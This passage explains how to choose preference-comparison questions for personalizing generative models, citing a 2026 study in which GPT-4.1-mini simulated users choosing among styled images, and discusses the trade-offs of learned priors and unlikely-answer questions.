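where p is the probability of choosing A. The most informative pairs differ a lot in features whose weights are uncertain but still leave the choice close to even. If only a person's taste for brevity is unknown, a pair that differs by two units of brevity provides as much information as four pairs that differ by one. When the person strongly prefers brief answers, the developer has to make the longer answer better in some other way to keep the choice close to even.

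In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) used this principle to learn tastes in images. GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, repeatedly choosing which of four images best matched a style, such as watercolour or film noir. With the designed questions, the learned model predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level as the number of training choices fell from 300 to 60, but declined with random questions. However, 60 choices is more than most people give, and a language model following a one-line style description is probably more consistent than a person.

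The method starts from a zero prior mean. A developer could combine it with a learned prior by adding the information from each question to the prior's precision. The method would then avoid asking about tastes that hardly vary between people. This would be efficient for a user who belongs to the population, but it would make it harder to notice a user who does not.

Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to B by 3 units. Asking someone to choose between them gives less than a fifth as much information about reward as an evenly balanced choice, so a design meant for learning tastes would leave it out. But a typical person would choose B only 5% of the time, and would give the unlikely answer to two such questions only about 0.2% of the time. Two such questions can therefore reveal a disagreement that ten evenly balanced ones could miss, although someone who clicks at random will sometimes give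 both unlikely answers too.
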